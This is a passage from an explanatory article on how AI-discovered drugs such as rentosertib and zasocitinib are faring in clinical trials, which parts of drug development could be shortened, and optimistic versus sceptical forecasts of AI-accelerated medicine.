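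Later evidence has not settled the question. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count, presented at a cancer conference that year, in which 60 of 117 AI-enabled treatments had completed phase 1. Many of the other 57 may still be in phase 1, so the 51% is not a success rate. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, concluded that AI-discovered compounds move through trials at about the same rate as other drugs.

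There have also been prominent failures. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. The developers of DSP-1181 dropped it despite good safety results in phase 1. Whether that counts as a phase 1 success depends on the definition, and a few such cases can change a success rate based on only 24 drugs.

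### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest test so far of relying on AI throughout drug discovery. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scarring makes the lungs progressively stiffer. One of the company's AI systems identified the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another generated the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months. The company then gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial.

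The first trial in patients involved 71 adults with IPF in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. Each group therefore had about 18 people. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug was generally well tolerated, although a few people had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

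The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports the average changes and their 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose (60 mg once a day) | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |

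The difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% interval of about −10 to 250 ml by a rough calculation from the two intervals, which just includes zero. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. The finding is encouraging, particularly because approved drugs only slow the disease, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). But on its own it is weak evidence that the drug works. Results for quality of life were largely inconclusive, though coughing improved at the highest dose.

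Phase 3, which will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, should be much more informative. If half the patients receive the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as before, and the uncertainty in the difference will be about a third as large. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. The lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

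That last stage alone will take at least twice as long as finding the target and designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. It adds that none of this matters if the drugs fail in trials.

### Has any AI-discovered drug been approved?

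No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked on 18 November 2026, and the earliest decision is due in 2027. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 new drugs by 9 October, but the agency doesn't record whether AI helped to discover them. Whether any of them counts as "AI-discovered" therefore depends on the definition used.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug"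 for a compound identified in 2020.

China has already given conditional approval to a drug that AI helped to find, Mprosevir, for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Its developers used a chemical screening method to reduce a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model then narrowed these to nine, six of which were highly active in the laboratory. The model was useful because it saved the team from testing about 90 molecules, but most people would not call that discovering the drug.

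Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug candidate, took three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials. This was fast partly because people with mild COVID-19 usually recover within days or weeks, so researchers can soon tell whether a drug helps, whereas lung scarring and macular degeneration develop over years.

### Which parts of a trial can be shorter

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial should take about 37 months from the first dose to the main results, but each patient takes the drug for only 12 months. Much of the remaining time goes to recruitment, because the last patients to join start their year of treatment long after the first. Recruitment is also slow for Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody, GB-0895. The company dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trials in January 2026 and doesn't expect to finish enrolling patients until the first half of 2028.

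Opening more hospitals to a trial can speed up recruitment, and software that searches medical records for suitable patients may help. AI can also write documents, clean data and assist with measurements. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that in December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. If everything in the rentosertib trial except the year of treatment took half as long, the trial would last about 25 months instead of 37.

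Regulators control another part of the schedule. The FDA gives zasocitinib priority review, under which it normally aims to decide about four months sooner than in a standard review. Regulators can also let trial phases overlap, or grant conditional approval and ask for more evidence later.

The time a disease takes to respond is harder to shorten, but researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign of benefit. In 2023 the FDA approved pegcetacoplan for an advanced form of dry AMD because it slowed the growth of the damaged area of the retina, although the trials had not shown that it preserved patients' sight. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approving it for that reason. A trial of ripasudil could use a similar measure and finish sooner, but it might not show whether the drug helps people see.

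A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial to show it. Suppose 12% of patients improve on placebo and 70% on the drug, roughly as with zasocitinib. By a standard calculation, about ten patients per group are enough for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If only 16% improved on the drug, the trial would need about 1,600 per group.

Zasocitinib's trials nevertheless involved nearly 3,000 people, partly because approval depends on more than beating a placebo. Researchers also compared it with another drug, followed patients for a year and looked for side effects. If a dangerous side effect affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That number is the same for a more effective drug, though people will accept more risk from one, since a cure for a fatal disease can be worth taking even if rare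 side effects are still unknown.

### Forecasts of rapid progress

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* relies partly on this point about strong effects. He predicted that once AI systems outperform leading scientists in most fields, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century" and included in it the defeat of most infectious diseases and cancers. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. His counterexample was the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within about nine months.

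Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data and human institutions as limits on how much intelligence can speed up discovery, and accepts that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. For these reasons, he predicts a speed-up of about ten times instead of a hundred. He expects AI systems to find ways around many of the limits over time, for instance by inventing better measurements.

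A tenfold increase in approved drugs would be difficult but is conceivable. If the number of trials stayed the same, the chance of approval would have to rise from 10% to 100%. If the chance rose to 40%, hospitals would have to run two and a half times as many trials, which would be easier if each needed fewer patients. Shorter trials would also let researchers learn far more from one generation of drugs before designing the next, because a decade has room for only one generation if testing takes eight years, but five if it takes two.

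Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could help cure all diseases, maybe within a decade or so. He also suggested that designing a drug could take months or weeks instead of years. Testing now takes eight years, so a drug would have to enter trials by about 2027 to reach patients by 2035. Meeting his timetable would therefore require much faster trials, or some other way to establish that a drug works, as well as faster design.

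Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, makes a broader and looser prediction of a golden age of science over the next few decades. He expects AI to shorten the time from an experiment to a theory that explains it by at least a factor of ten. But he says this step is typically short already, and gives the example of Watson and Crick, who needed a year to work out the structure of DNA once the data existed. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a short step does little to shorten the whole cycle. His stronger argument is that AI can pursue many questions at once and combine ideas from distant fields. He accepts that some essential task may still need people, but he bets that this won't last long.

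### The sceptics, and what divides them from the optimists

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Stroebl on the limits of repeated sampling, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, whose economic effects took decades to appear because people had to develop applications and reorganise work around them. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can harm people.

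In their essay *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor go further, and argue that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century but progress has not kept up. If the bottleneck is in understanding and checking results, more papers may make it worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue. Smith starts from a similar observation, that science now gets less out of each researcher, but cites research that blames much of the decline on the falling average ability of a growing number of researchers, which AI could reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how science is organised, which more researchers would not fix.

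Much of the disagreement about medicine is about why drugs fail in patients. If researchers keep missing clues that are already in the data, a better reasoner could choose better targets and avoid many of the failures. If nobody has yet measured what matters, someone has to test the drugs to find out, unless a superior reasoner needs as little evidence as Yudkowsky believes. The phase 2 results so far are ordinary, which fits the sceptical view better. But they come from very few drugs, and some of these, such as zasocitinib, which dates from 2020, long predate today's models. Most drugs that companies are designing now will not have phase 3 results until the 2030s.

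The optimists also assume that new drugs will have much larger effects than today's, and that regulators and hospitals will adapt to such drugs. The COVID-19 vaccines only partly support these assumptions. Their trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus and because governments made the vaccines a priority. A highly effective drug for a slowly progressing disease would still need time to show its benefit, and most drugs won't get the same government support.

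### Google DeepMind's proposals

In its July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind asks governments and research funders to increase the capacity for testing ideas. It proposes more money for public laboratories, which could rent bench space or instrument time to researchers testing AI-generated hypotheses. Governments could also build central automated laboratories for many researchers to share, as they share particle accelerators. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test ideas that its agents helped produce.

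Google DeepMind also wants public funding to give all scientists access to good agents, partly so that people outside AI companies can evaluate them. It wants governments to make public data easier for agents to use, and to protect medical records with privacy measures like those of OpenSAFELY, a British system that lets researchers analyse health data securely. For peer review, it suggests that authors attach a short record of the prompts and outputs behind their main ideas, and that reviewers use agents for more objective tasks such as finding errors.

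Google DeepMind would benefit from some of this spending, particularly spending on access to agents. The case for more laboratories is still sound, but they cover only the early tests of new drugs. More laboratories would help most if their experiments better predicted which drugs work in patients, because that could raise the phase 2 success rate. If the laboratories only produced more candidates of today's quality, hospitals would need more patients for trials, and most of the extra drugs would fail.
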